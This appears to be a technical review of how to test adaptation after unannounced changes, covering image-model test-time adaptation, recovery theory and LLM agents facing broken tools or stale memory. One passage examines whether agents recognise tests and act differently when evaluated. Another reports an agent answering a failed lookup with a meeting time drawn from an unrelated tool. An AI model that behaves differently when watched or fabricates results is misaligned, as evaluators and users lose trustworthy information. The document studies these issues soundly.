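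Most protocols also hold back the next batch until the model has finished adapting. In *Tempora* (2026), batches arrive at a fixed rate, like frames from a camera, and wait in a limited queue that discards batches when full, so a model that adapts too slowly misses some of them. Iftee and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per batch for Tent, 0.30 for ROID and 1.85 for CoTTA, the 2022 method that introduced the continual sequence. If a batch arrived every half-second on the same hardware, CoTTA could handle only about one in four. A recovery time counted in updates would leave out the other three, so testers should count every batch that arrives.

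### The batches that mean error hides

The usual score is the error rate averaged over all 15 corruptions at the highest severity. With 10,000 images per corruption and batches of 200, each corruption's error rate is an average over 50 batches. A model with a 60% error rate in the first five batches and 20% in the other 45 gets the same average as a model that stays at 24% throughout.

A tester can show the transition by recording the error of every batch, aligning the batches by their distance from the last change, and averaging across changes. If the error rate is 60%, an estimate from one batch of 200 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging the first batch after each of 15 changes cuts this to about 0.9 points. Since some corruptions are harder than others, the tester should repeat the run with the corruptions in different orders.

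Iftee and colleagues propose a single figure for adaptation speed. They smooth the accuracy curve and count the steps it takes to reach 80% of its maximum. They divide the average size of the upward movements by that number, then subtract a penalty for variation. But a model that stays at a low accuracy reaches 80% of its maximum immediately, and a model that recovers from a large drop is penalised for recovering. The accuracy curve itself is easier to interpret, as is the time taken to recover to a target set independently of the curve.

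Mean error can also hide a slow decline. In the results that Maharana and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10-C, Tent had a mean error of 20.7%, compared with 20.4% for a baseline that recalculates normalisation statistics without training any weights. Tent's error was 5.5 points lower than the baseline's over the first three corruptions but 1.7 points higher over the other twelve. The first three are all kinds of noise, which Tent may handle better than other corruptions, and the fixed order of corruptions makes it impossible to rule this out. However, Iftee and colleagues found that resetting Tent before each corruption cut its error on the same images from 20.0% to 18.2%, so errors carried over from earlier corruptions probably explain part of the decline.

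The survey lists further limits of the standard protocol. The protocol changes only the look of the images, never the correct answers or the set of classes. Methods can exploit its fixed order, and it applies the most severe damage to every image. Its large batches of unrelated images favour methods in which a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the labels. A model can therefore score well and still fail in a service that receives consecutive video frames.

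### Why short streams miss late collapse

In the standard protocol, one pass through ImageNet-C contains 75,000 images. According to Maharana and colleagues, Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the corruption sequence, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model. Tent's error after one round was about 20%, so a test that ended there would have made it look like a clear improvement.

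Ten rounds may not be enough either. The survey describes CoTTA and RoTTA as stable over repeated rounds. CoTTA randomly restores some of its original weights, and RoTTA keeps a balanced store of recent images. Lim and colleagues tested both on Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark of long, gradual streams made from ImageNet photographs. On its easiest level, the unadapted model classified 33.9% of images correctly, CoTTA 17.5% and RoTTA 2.3%. The two tests differ in more than length, since CCC also has more classes than the CIFAR sets and blends its corruptions, but stability in the shorter test did not guarantee stability in the longer one.

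*RDumb++* (2026) uses nine CCC streams of one million images each, with three random seeds at each of three speeds of change, because shorter tests may not reveal collapse or slowly accumulating damage. Most published tests include tens of changes at most, and Maharana and colleagues call for tests with hundreds or thousands.

The right test length depends on how long the model will run without a restart. At 10,000 images a day, a test of one million images covers 100 days of service. An operator who restores the original weights every night needs to test a day's worth of images, starting from those weights, under each condition the model may meet.

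### When and where to reset

CCC and the simplest defence against collapse both come from Press, Schneider, Kümmerer and Bethge (2023). Their method, RDumb, restores all the trained weights to their original values at a fixed interval, for example every 1,000 batches. Lim and colleagues compared it with their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), by adding each to ETA and to ROID. These are the percentages of images classified correctly:

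| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Periodic resets rescued ETA but, except on the hardest level, did little for ROID, which already pulls its weights back towards their original values. ASR did best throughout, although the way the result is reported makes its advantage on CCC-Hard look larger. Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the previous best, which is a rise from 15.4% to 22.2% of images classified correctly, so the model still gets more than three quarters wrong. They also chose the settings on a held-out part of CCC-Hard.

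ASR times its resets by measuring how concentrated the model's predictions are on a few classes. It averages the model's raw outputs over a batch, converts them into class probabilities and computes Σ p_c ln p_c, which rises towards zero as fewer classes dominate. When this value exceeds its running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and it resets more layers the larger the excess. The measure uses no labels, yet on CCC-Hard it tracked accuracy with a correlation of 0.88. When Lim and colleagues used a fixed reset schedule instead, average accuracy over the three levels of CCC fell by 2.5 points, and when they reset every layer, it fell by 2.9.

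A batch that really contains mostly one class also looks concentrated and can trigger a needless reset. Lim and colleagues argue that these resets do little harm, because training on such a batch would bias the model anyway. In one test, making these resets more frequent even improved accuracy.

With ETA on CCC-Hard, RDumb's resets raised accuracy over the whole stream from 0.3% to 9.8%, even though the average reset immediately lowered it by about two points. Lim and colleagues compared the ten batches before each reset with the ten after it. Accuracy rose in about 60% of cases, by an average of 4.3 points, and fell in the other 40%, by an average of 11.6 points.

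After a fall, RDumb took 214 batches on average to recover and ASR took 32. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up about a fifth of RDumb's running time. But only about 40% of resets caused a fall, so the share is nearer 9% if the 214 batches apply only to those. They also count a model as recovered only when it matches its best single score from the ten batches before the fall, which is a hard target. Even if scores only varied at random around a constant level, matching that score would take up to 47 batches on average, with the same cap of 1,000. ASR's 32 batches may therefore reflect little more than chance, while RDumb's 214 suggest a real delay.

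Fixed reset schedules work less well when changes are irregular. Lim and colleagues modified one set of CCC-Hard streams so that each corruption lasted 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. On these streams, ROID scored 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with RDumb and 21.6% with ASR. On the original streams, where changes were evenly spaced, RDumb had raised ROID's score from 9.6% to 14.0%.

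When conditions recur, a full reset discards adaptation that could have helped. Lim and colleagues repeated four severe ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. Between the first and last visits, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.0% with ROID and from 35.7% to 43.0% with ASR, but only from 35.6% to 35.8% with RDumb, which resets the whole model. ASR also keeps an average of the weights from before its resets and pulls important weights back towards it. Without this step, its accuracy on the last visit was 41.2%.

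### A definition of recovery without labels

*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) sets out a theory of how fast such models can recover. Let Eₜ be the model's excess error at step t, meaning its expected loss on the real task minus a target loss. After a single change, with conditions constant from then on, the recovery complexity is

τ(ε, δ) = the smallest t such that P(Eᵤ > ε) ≤ δ for every u ≥ t.

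Recovery time is the first time after which the chance of an excess error above ε stays at or below δ. By this definition, a model that performs well after 50 batches but collapses after 20,000 had not recovered at batch 50.

To estimate τ, a tester can run the same change many times and record, for each batch, the share of runs whose excess error is above ε. With 100 runs and δ = 0.05, recovery begins after the last batch in which more than five runs exceed ε. The estimate covers only the length of the test. The limit δ applies to each batch separately, so with δ = 0.05 a recovered model could still exceed ε in 50 of the next 1,000 batches.

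The target loss is the loss of the model that does best on the stand-in objective among models with weights close to the original, not the lowest possible loss. If the objective is a poor guide to the task, a model can meet the target and still be inaccurate. A tester should therefore report accuracy alongside τ.

### How fast recovery can be

The theory describes the quality of the stand-in objective ψ by comparing its gradient with that of the real loss ℓ:

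⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ.

The left-hand side is positive when a step that improves the stand-in objective also improves the task objective. A larger α means a stronger useful signal, and ζ allows for misalignment between the two objectives.

Correlation between inputs weakens the signal further, because 200 consecutive video frames contain less information than 200 unrelated photographs. If the dependence between inputs i places apart is at most ϱⁱ, a batch of B inputs is worth at least B/C unrelated ones in the theory, where

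C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ).

For ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 200 has an effective size of 40. For ϱ = 0.81, the effective size is only about 5.

With a perfectly aligned objective (ζ = 0), every method that relies on noisy gradients of the stand-in needs at least on the order of C/(Bα²ε) steps in the worst case. One plain gradient step per batch achieves recovery within the order of

C/(Bα²ε) × log((Δ + ε)/ε),

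where Δ limits the size of the change. The two bounds match except for the logarithm, so a cleverer update rule could not improve much on the simple one without better feedback or further assumptions. Halving α quadruples the recovery time, while halving the effective batch size or the tolerated error doubles it, apart from the logarithm. The size of the change has a much weaker effect.

In a simulation with one parameter, recovery took 322 steps with α at 0.05, 77 at 0.1 and 19 at 0.2. Raising the batch size from 1 to 64 cut recovery from about 324 steps to 6. These results confirm the formulas when their assumptions hold.

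The upper bound also requires ζ to be small relative to εδ. According to the paper, no method can guarantee recovery when ζ is larger, but the proof shows only that a small ζ is sufficient. The paper's lower bound becomes weaker as ζ grows, so the theory does not establish how much misalignment slows recovery.

The paper's tests on real images support the importance of alignment, which was measured for Tent using labels withheld from it. On ImageNet-C with unrelated images, alignment was positive and accuracy rose by 14.7 points. With the most strongly correlated images, alignment was slightly negative, accuracy fell by 12.7 points, and Tent did worse on all 15 corruptions. The sign of the alignment matched whether Tent raised or lowered accuracy, but its size was a poor predictor of the gain across datasets, since CIFAR-10-C had the weakest alignment and the largest gain.

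### From one recovery to a whole stream

For a stream of T steps with K changes, the share of steps with an excess error above ε is, on average, at most

δ + (K + 1)τ/T.

The extra 1 accounts for the period when the model first adapts to the stream. With 10,000 batches, nine changes, a recovery time of 100 batches and δ = 0.05, the limit is 15%. With 99 changes it is 105%, which guarantees nothing, because the recovery periods could fill the whole stream.

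Dynamic regret, the summed shortfall against the best choice at each moment, does not distinguish a short, large failure from a small, permanent one. Suppose one model has an excess error of 0.5 for 100 batches and none for the next 900, while another has 0.05 for all 1,000. Both have a dynamic regret of 50. If the limit ε is 0.1, the first model exceeds it for 100 batches and the second never does. A bound on the share of bad steps also bounds regret, but the regret bound usually grows in proportion to the length of the stream. The target also differs from the usual one for regret, because it depends on what the model can learn from the stand-in objective.

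### Assumptions that a deployment may break

Real conditions rarely stay constant between changes. The theory treats gradual drift as a series of steps, with a new step starting whenever the data has moved more than Δ/2 from where the last one began. If V is the total movement, there are at most 2V/Δ steps, rounded up, but ε has to exceed Δ times a constant that reflects how sensitive the losses are to the data. The theorem assumes that the model recovers on each step, even though the data keeps moving during it.

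Abrupt changes cause a different problem, because Δ must be at least twice the largest movement between two batches. The paper's inequalities imply that the tolerated error is then larger than any extra error one such movement could add. The staircase is therefore useful mainly for drift that builds up over many batches. If conditions are constant between abrupt changes, a tester can drop the staircase and count the recovery periods directly.

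The proofs also require the weights to stay near their original values and α to stay positive. A collapsing model may break both conditions, and an operator without labels cannot measure α while the model is in use. In the tests with Tent, correlated inputs alone made the alignment negative, so an operator cannot use the theory to certify in advance that a particular deployment is safe.

The model cannot adapt to a change that affects only the correct answers. If a factory tightens its definition of a defect, its inspection camera still sends the same pictures, so the stand-in objective has the same value.

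## Changing the environment within an agent's session

The context that helps a language-model agent adapt during a session can also make adapting harder. After 50 successful calls to one tool, the agent's context contains 50 examples of a method that may stop working when the environment changes. To test how well the agent adapts, a tester lets it work until it regularly uses the same method, changes the environment without telling it, and observes what it does next.

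### Aligning runs and adding a control

Suppose a tester runs many sessions of the refund agent and switches the tool from euros to cents once in each, with the switches spread evenly over requests 41 to 60. In every session the success rate falls from 90% to 40% for five requests and then returns to normal. If the tester averages the sessions by request number, at most a quarter of them are at the lower rate at any one request, so the average never falls below 77.5%. The tester can see the full 50-point drop by using event alignment, which means numbering the requests in each session from the first one after the switch.

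The no-change control is a matching set of sessions in which the tool keeps taking euros. Suppose the success rate was 95% before the change and is 60% twenty requests after it. If the control has fallen to 88% by the same request, the change accounts for 28 points of the fall. The other seven points have another cause; for example, agents may get worse as their context fills up, or the later requests may be harder. Running both sets at the same time also controls for any update to the model during the test.

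The closest control for an agent is a copy of the same session. The tester saves the session just before the change and continues it twice, once with the change and once without. Because both continuations share a history, the agent's earlier actions cannot explain a difference between them. The model's answers still vary at random, so the tester needs many saved sessions, and several continuations of one session do not count as independent sessions.

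The control does not show whether the old habit caused the failure. To find out, the tester needs sessions that begin in the new environment, similar to the tests Xu and colleagues ran on agents without earlier experience. The control also does not distinguish an agent that missed the change from one that noticed it but could not find another way. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with three versions of each task: the original, one with a changed environment, and one with the same change in which the instructions mention the change without giving advice.

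On one set of 140 command-line tasks, seven models averaged 84.1% on the originals and 53.4% on the changed versions. Telling the models about the change recovered a substantial part of the loss. The changes were in place from the start, so these tasks test assumptions a model brings to a session, not habits it forms during one. A model's score on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well it adapted. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%.

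### Making sure the change reaches the agent

A silent change doesn't test adaptation if the agent has no outdated habit to overcome, as when the tool switches to cents before the agent first uses it. It also fails as a test if the agent never calls the tool again and so never encounters the change. The tester should therefore record when the change happens and when the agent first encounters it. The time users wait for correct service is counted from the change, while the agent's speed in responding to evidence is measured from that first encounter.

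*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into simulated office software. The program changes a record only after the agent has received the old value, and it logs every screen the agent receives. In one control, the program changes nothing. In another, it changes an unrelated record at the same moment, to show whether a change of any kind disturbs the agent.

In the clinic task, the location of an appointment changes while the agent is booking it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 cases when nothing drew attention to the change, in 2 of 16 when the confirmation page added a reminder and a link to the record, and in 15 of 16 when the page showed the new location. In an insurance task, where a policy limit changes, the same model succeeded in all 10 cases without help, perhaps because the instructions referred to the policy in force at approval. Claude Sonnet 5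 succeeded in 1 of 10 cases without help and in 9 of 10 when it saw the current policy again.

These comparisons measure the effect of the display, because the record changed in all the runs being compared. As Kadu and colleagues point out, they cannot measure how much harm the change itself did, which would require a comparison with the no-change runs.

### Two options whose payoffs reverse

Psychologists study flexibility with reversal learning, in which a participant learns which of two options gives better rewards, and then the rewards swap. Continuing to choose the formerly better option after the swap is called perseveration. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three language models on this task.

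On each of 250 trials, the model chose between two planets, E and V, and won or lost 100 coins. A hidden state set the odds. In state 0, E won 80% of the time and V 20%. In state 2 these odds were reversed, and in state 1 both planets won half the time. Each state had a target planet, which was the better one or, in state 1, the one that had recently been worse. The state ended once 7 of the model's last 10 choices were the target, or after 16 trials otherwise.

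The fixed schedule cycled through states 0, 1 and 2 in order. The random schedule switched to either of the other two states with equal probability. Each model played 200 times under each schedule. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times, but didn't specify when.

The table gives the averages. Lose-shift is the share of losses after which the player switched planets, counting only pairs of trials within one state. Regret is the shortfall in expected coins over a window of up to 20 trials after a change of state.

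| Player | Schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Regret (coins) | Wins in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 117.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131.1 |
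| Humans | Human data | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137.4 |

All three models almost always stayed with a planet after a win, and they switched after a loss much less often than people did. But switching after every loss is not ideal when the better planet loses one time in five. Ignoring ties, a player who is 90% sure of having chosen the better planet should still be 69% sure after one loss, so staying is the better bet. A second loss in a row lowers that to 36%. On the random schedule, Gemini-3-Flash won almost as often as people did, though it switched after a loss less than half as often.

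The human figures also need some care. They come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), in which participants chose between a circle and a square for real money under the same rule for ending a state. The paper's own analysis excluded anyone whose accuracy fell below 55%. If the comparison with the models uses only the remaining participants, it compares selected people with unselected model runs.

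Total wins are hard to interpret in this task. A player choosing by coin flip would win 125 times on average, more than DeepSeek-V3.2 won on either schedule and more than GPT-5.2 won on the fixed one. One reason is that a player who finds the better planet soon triggers the next change. If a player needs seven trials to switch and then chooses correctly seven times, the state ends with as many wrong choices as right ones. Because correct choices trigger the changes, players who adapt quickly also face more of them than players who are stuck.

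DeepSeek-V3.2's total of 84 wins is still oddly low. On the fixed schedule, a player who always chose the same planet could expect about 100 wins or more, whichever planet it was. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched after only 3.5% of its losses, so it should have done about as well, unless its few switches came at unusually bad moments or the program differed from the published rules.

### Why perseveration rose while regret fell

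Every model perseverated for longer on the random schedule, yet had lower regret and more wins. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent and that rigid behaviour can coexist with better overall results. But their definition of perseveration could by itself produce much of this pattern.

Perseveration is measured from the start of each state that has a better planet. It is the number of trials in a row on which the model chooses the planet that was better in the last such state, ignoring any tied state in between. On the fixed schedule, the better planet is always different from the last one. On the random schedule, the states can run 0, 1, 0, so that E is best, then tied, then best again. A model that keeps choosing E in the third state is right and has zero regret, but the formula counts each of those choices as perseveration.

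On the random schedule, half of the states with a better planet follow a tie, and in half of those cases the planet that was better before the tie is better again. A quarter of all measurements are therefore not reversals.

For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose Gemini-3-Flash persevered after real reversals for 7.2 trials, as it did on the fixed schedule. The other quarter of the counts would then have to average about 18 to bring its overall average up to 10.1, and the corresponding figure for GPT-5.2 is about 22. Such counts are plausible, because a model that rightly stays with E until the state ends will probably continue for several trials into the next one. The same assumption explains the two models' lower regret if they made only one or two wrong choices in the recurring cases. It does not fully explain the result for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose regret would have fallen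 only to 609 coins even if those cases had added nothing to it. The estimate is approximate because ties also come before real reversals less often on the random schedule.

The formula's second problem is that it counts trials until the model first chooses the other planet, even if the state ends before then. This is how the average can reach 19.6 or 27.4 trials when no state lasts longer than 16. A model that never switched could get a count of more than 200 from one early reversal, and the counts for later reversals would include many of the same trials. Regret is summed only until the state ends, so it never covers the full 20-trial window. Each wrong choice loses an expected 60 coins, which limits regret to 960 over 16 trials.

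A better measure would include only real reversals, stop when the state ends, and report separately how often the model never switched. The published averages still show that DeepSeek-V3.2 was much less flexible than the other two models, but not that unpredictability made any model more rigid.

Wang, Ward and Zhang also looked for the cause of the rigidity by fitting a simple learning rule to the choices. After an outcome r of +1 or −1, the value Q of the chosen planet changes by

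η(r − Q),

with one learning rate η for wins and another for losses. The probability of choosing E is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_E − Q_V))),

where a larger β means that choices follow small differences in value more strictly. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek-V3.2's learning rate for losses was 0.026, compared with 0.755 for people, so it learned almost nothing from losing. Gemini-3-Flash learned equally from wins and losses, but its β was 7.4, compared with 1.3 for people. If one planet's value is 0.2 higher, a β of 7.4 means choosing it 81% of the time, and a β of 1.3 means choosing it 56% of the time.

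Two models can therefore look similarly slow to adapt for different reasons. But the inferred reason depends on the learning rule used. With a version of the rule that also updates the value of the unchosen planet, Gemini-3-Flash's learning rates were 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses.

The study has no runs in which the state stays the same, so it cannot show how often each model would have switched anyway. Changing the payoffs once, at a fixed trial, makes it easier to align the runs and to add a control. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reversed the payoffs after trial 50, regardless of the player's choices. It tested Centaur, a language model that imitates participants in psychology experiments, and found only a weak response that varied widely between runs. Some runs showed no response to the reversal, which an average curve would have hidden.

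### Tools that silently stop working

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, another test from psychology, people sort cards by an unstated rule, such as matching colours, and are told only whether each choice is correct. When the rule changes, they have to drop the old one, which psychologists call set-shifting. Continuing to follow the old rule is a perseverative error. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people showed the opposite pattern. Some of those models were also accurate overall, so a high share of perseverative errors can come from a small total number of errors.

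*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the cards with tools. The agent arranges meetings using three groups of five tools, here called A, B and C. All the tools look up free time slots and take the same inputs, but only one group works at a time. The others return only a failure message. The tools' names and descriptions don't show which group works, and nobody tells the agent when this changes.

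Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then B replaces it. After turn 40, the program makes three copies of the session. A works again in one, C works for the first time in another, and B keeps working in the third, which is the no-change control. After turn 65, the first two copies each split into three in the same way, and all sessions end by turn 90. Ye ran this tree 16 times for each of four models.

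A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools it needs, and does nothing forbidden, such as sending an email without permission. The table shows the share of turns 41 to 65 that were complete.

| Model | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
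| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

After the change to C, 61% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's turns were incomplete. In the control, where nothing changed, 20% were incomplete, so the change accounts for only 41 of those 61 percentage points. MiMo-V2.5 coped almost perfectly when an old group returned but badly when it had to try an unused one.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sessions differed in a way that the averages don't show. In 12 of the 16, the agent had settled on B before turn 41. When it then failed to use C, it almost always went back to B, which is perseveration in the usual sense. In some of the other four, it had stayed with A since the start and ignored both changes. In one such session, a user asked for a Tuesday morning meeting and every slot lookup failed. The agent drafted a message proposing 1:30 p.m., a time it had found in the output of a time-zone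 tool.

### Completing the task while still calling broken tools

GPT-5.5 completed most turns but did badly on Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy (Φ). The target share s is the fraction of slot-lookup calls that go to the working group, and Φ is the product of the target shares from the successive periods that follow each possible change. GPT-5.5's share was about 0.52 after each of two changes, which gives a Φ of about 0.27, even though it completed practically every turn when A came back.

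The two measures differ because GPT-5.5 often called several groups in one turn. Ye sorts turns into four route classes:

- R₁: the agent calls only the working group.
- R₂: it calls the working group and one other.
- R₃: it calls the working group and both others.
- R\*: it does not call the working group at all.

Once C started working, GPT-5.5 called all three groups in 51% of turns and did not call C in 13%. One successful call was enough to complete a turn, no matter how many others failed.

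Some searching is sensible just after a change, but GPT-5.5 also searched in the no-change control. Its target share was 0.52 when B kept working, the same as when A returned. Nearly half of its calls went to broken tools long after the last change. This habit is wasteful, but it is not a failure to adapt, and a low Φ alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

The habit of calling several tools for the same task is riskier with some tools than with others. Extra lookups take time and money, but they protect the agent when one source fails. An agent that calls three refund tools in the hope that one works could pay a customer three times.

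### An instruction to switch after failure

Ye then added an instruction to the agent's prompt. It told the agent to keep using the tool that had last succeeded, to switch to another group as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups in one turn. The scores with the instruction come from eight runs per model:

| Model | Φ without the instruction | Φ with it | Turns that missed C, without | Turns that missed C, with |
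|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's target share rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but this overstates the benefit to users, because the instruction not to mix groups raises that share directly, even if the agent was already completing the task. The share of turns that missed C fell from 18% to zero, which is a better guide to the practical gain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved more clearly, because it had been missing C much more often. In one session with the instruction, it tried B and A, found C on the same turn, and then used only C for at least the next nine turns.

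The instruction barely helped the other two models, and MiMo-V2.5 missed C more often with it, so an operator has to test such an instruction on the model that will use it. The instruction also depends on a visible failure, so it would not help the refund agent, whose tool accepts the old call and returns success. A clearer error message did not help much either. Φ hardly changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro when failed tools reported that they were temporarily unavailable, though Ye tried this on only a handful of sessions.

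### Measuring recovery from a faulty tool

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measure recovery from tool faults within a single task. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without faults, as a control, and once with each of four kinds of fault. The fault produces either an error message or plausible but wrong data, and is either temporary or permanent. An agent can overcome a temporary fault by trying again, but a permanent one requires it to use another tool or, if there is none, to stop and report the problem.

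The recovery rate is the share of runs with a valid recovery among those that actually met the fault. These are the averages for nine models that had been warned in the prompt that tools might fail:

| What the tool returns | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong data | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The warning helped some models a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there were no faults. With temporary error messages, it completed 49% without the warning and 75.5% with it. With temporary wrong data, it completed about 6% without the warning and about 28% with it.

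Recovery cost measures wasted effort. Let c be the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to the end of the task, and c\* the smallest number that would have been enough. A successful run costs

1 − c\*/max(c, c\*),

and an unsuccessful one costs 1. An agent that takes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. But Zhu and colleagues average the cost over all runs and count a run that never meets the fault as zero. If four runs in ten miss the fault and the other six each cost 0.5, the reported cost is 0.3. An agent can therefore look efficient because it seldom reached the faulty tool. Dividing by the number of runs that met the fault would correct this.

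In ToolMaze, the faults usually appear the first time the agent calls the tool, so it tests recovery from a surprise more than from a habit. To test both, a tester could let the agent use the tool successfully many times before introducing the fault.

The test also has to run long enough after the change. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents recover from their own mistakes on computer and web tasks, with no deliberate change to the environment. The median recovery took two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. Agents recovered from only 55% of their errors on computer tasks and 33% on web tasks.

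### How far the results apply to real agents

Tests with simulated tools can be repeated exactly, but the changes they simulate are tidier than most real ones. In Ye's test, a group of tools either always works or always fails, so one failure shows that the whole group is failing. Real services may fail one time in ten, which makes it harder to tell a lasting change from bad luck. The reversal task includes that uncertainty, but the agent only has to choose a letter.

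ToolMaze's wrong data is probably easier to spot than many real errors. Zhu and colleagues told the model that generated it to make the errors obvious, for example with a negative price or an update dated before the record existed. An amount given in cents instead of euros can look normal. Agents may therefore recover from changes of that kind even less often than ToolMaze's low recovery rates for wrong data suggest.

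The wording of a test can alter the results as much as the change in the environment does. In another of Ye's tests, with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when they were presented as rival providers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also narrowed its choice, but usually to a group that did not work. In the reversal task, Wang, Ward and Zhang found that the labels and order of the options made little difference, but they left other wording changes for later work. They also required a one-letter answer, so their results may not apply to agents that write out their reasoning before acting.

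Limited evidence suggests that the software around the model matters less. Ye repeated a shorter version of the tool test in a second harness, with four sessions for each of three models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro again tended to stay with its first choice, and GPT-5.5 again found the working group but also called others.

Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what an operator would find today. But Claude Opus 5's failures in the clinic task are one sign that the problem has not disappeared. Another is Wang and colleagues' finding in AdaExploreBench that GPT-6-Luna described the rule the same way before and after it changed in 65.6% of episodes, well above the average for all models.

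A model might also recognise the test from repeated requests or tools that fail without explanation. If it suspects a test, it may check its tools more carefully than it would in service. Ye searched the written reasoning of two models for references to a benchmark, test or experiment, and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. These counts are reassuring for those two models, but a word search cannot detect a suspicion that a model does not write down, and the published counts do not cover GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An operator can reduce the risk of recognition by replaying real requests from service logs and copying a change that the real tools have already gone through.

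## Testing agents that carry memory and skills across a change

An agent's memory files and skills persist between sessions, along with any outdated procedures in them. Suppose the refund agent has a note that the payments tool takes amounts in euros and a saved script that enters them that way. After the tool switches to cents, every new session still starts with that note and script, so restarting the agent doesn't help unless someone also corrects the files.

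A task score won't show whether the agent has corrected the outdated information it stored before the change. An agent that happens to read the current documentation can issue a correct refund and still leave an old note in memory that affects later tasks. The tester therefore has to inspect what the agent has stored as well as what it does. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing, repairing or removing it.

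### How stored experience misleads an agent

Xu and colleagues tested whether the form of storage matters, using tasks that an agent could rarely complete without something it had learned earlier, such as which two people make up "my review panel". The agent kept this knowledge in the conversation, in a memory file, in notes from which the software retrieved the three best matches, or in a script with an accompanying note. The service then changed without notice. Outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 points compared with up-to-date experience when it was kept in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points in the other three forms.

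In at least 95% of runs with outdated experience, the agents' first attempt contained the right people or other details, but often in the old format. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value, as did 92% of the notes that came with a script.

A longer history made the problem worse. After a change, 46% of runs succeeded with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. A tester who gives an agent one practice task may therefore underestimate the risk for an agent that has done the same job for months.

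The agent should also gain its experience by doing earlier tasks itself, rather than having the tester write that experience. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves, 88% of runs succeeded after the change if the task included a step that checked the result, compared with 58% if it didn't. The step helped because the agents copied it along with the outdated call.

Experience can make an agent less careful even in a stable environment. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small model streams of related tasks and replayed its earlier attempts in its context. The best version of this method raised its success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. The model looked up less information, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its work. The benefits outweighed the skipped checks while the environment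 stayed the same, but those checks may be the only way to notice a silent change.

### What the agent corrected, kept and lost

Suppose the refund agent's notes contain four facts: the tool takes amounts in euros, refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval, customers have 30 days to return goods, and Portuguese customers get replies in Portuguese. After the tool switches to cents, only the first fact is wrong. The agent can fail by leaving that fact uncorrected, or by rewriting all the notes and dropping the rule about manager approval. The tester should count separately how many outdated facts the agent corrected and how many valid ones it kept.

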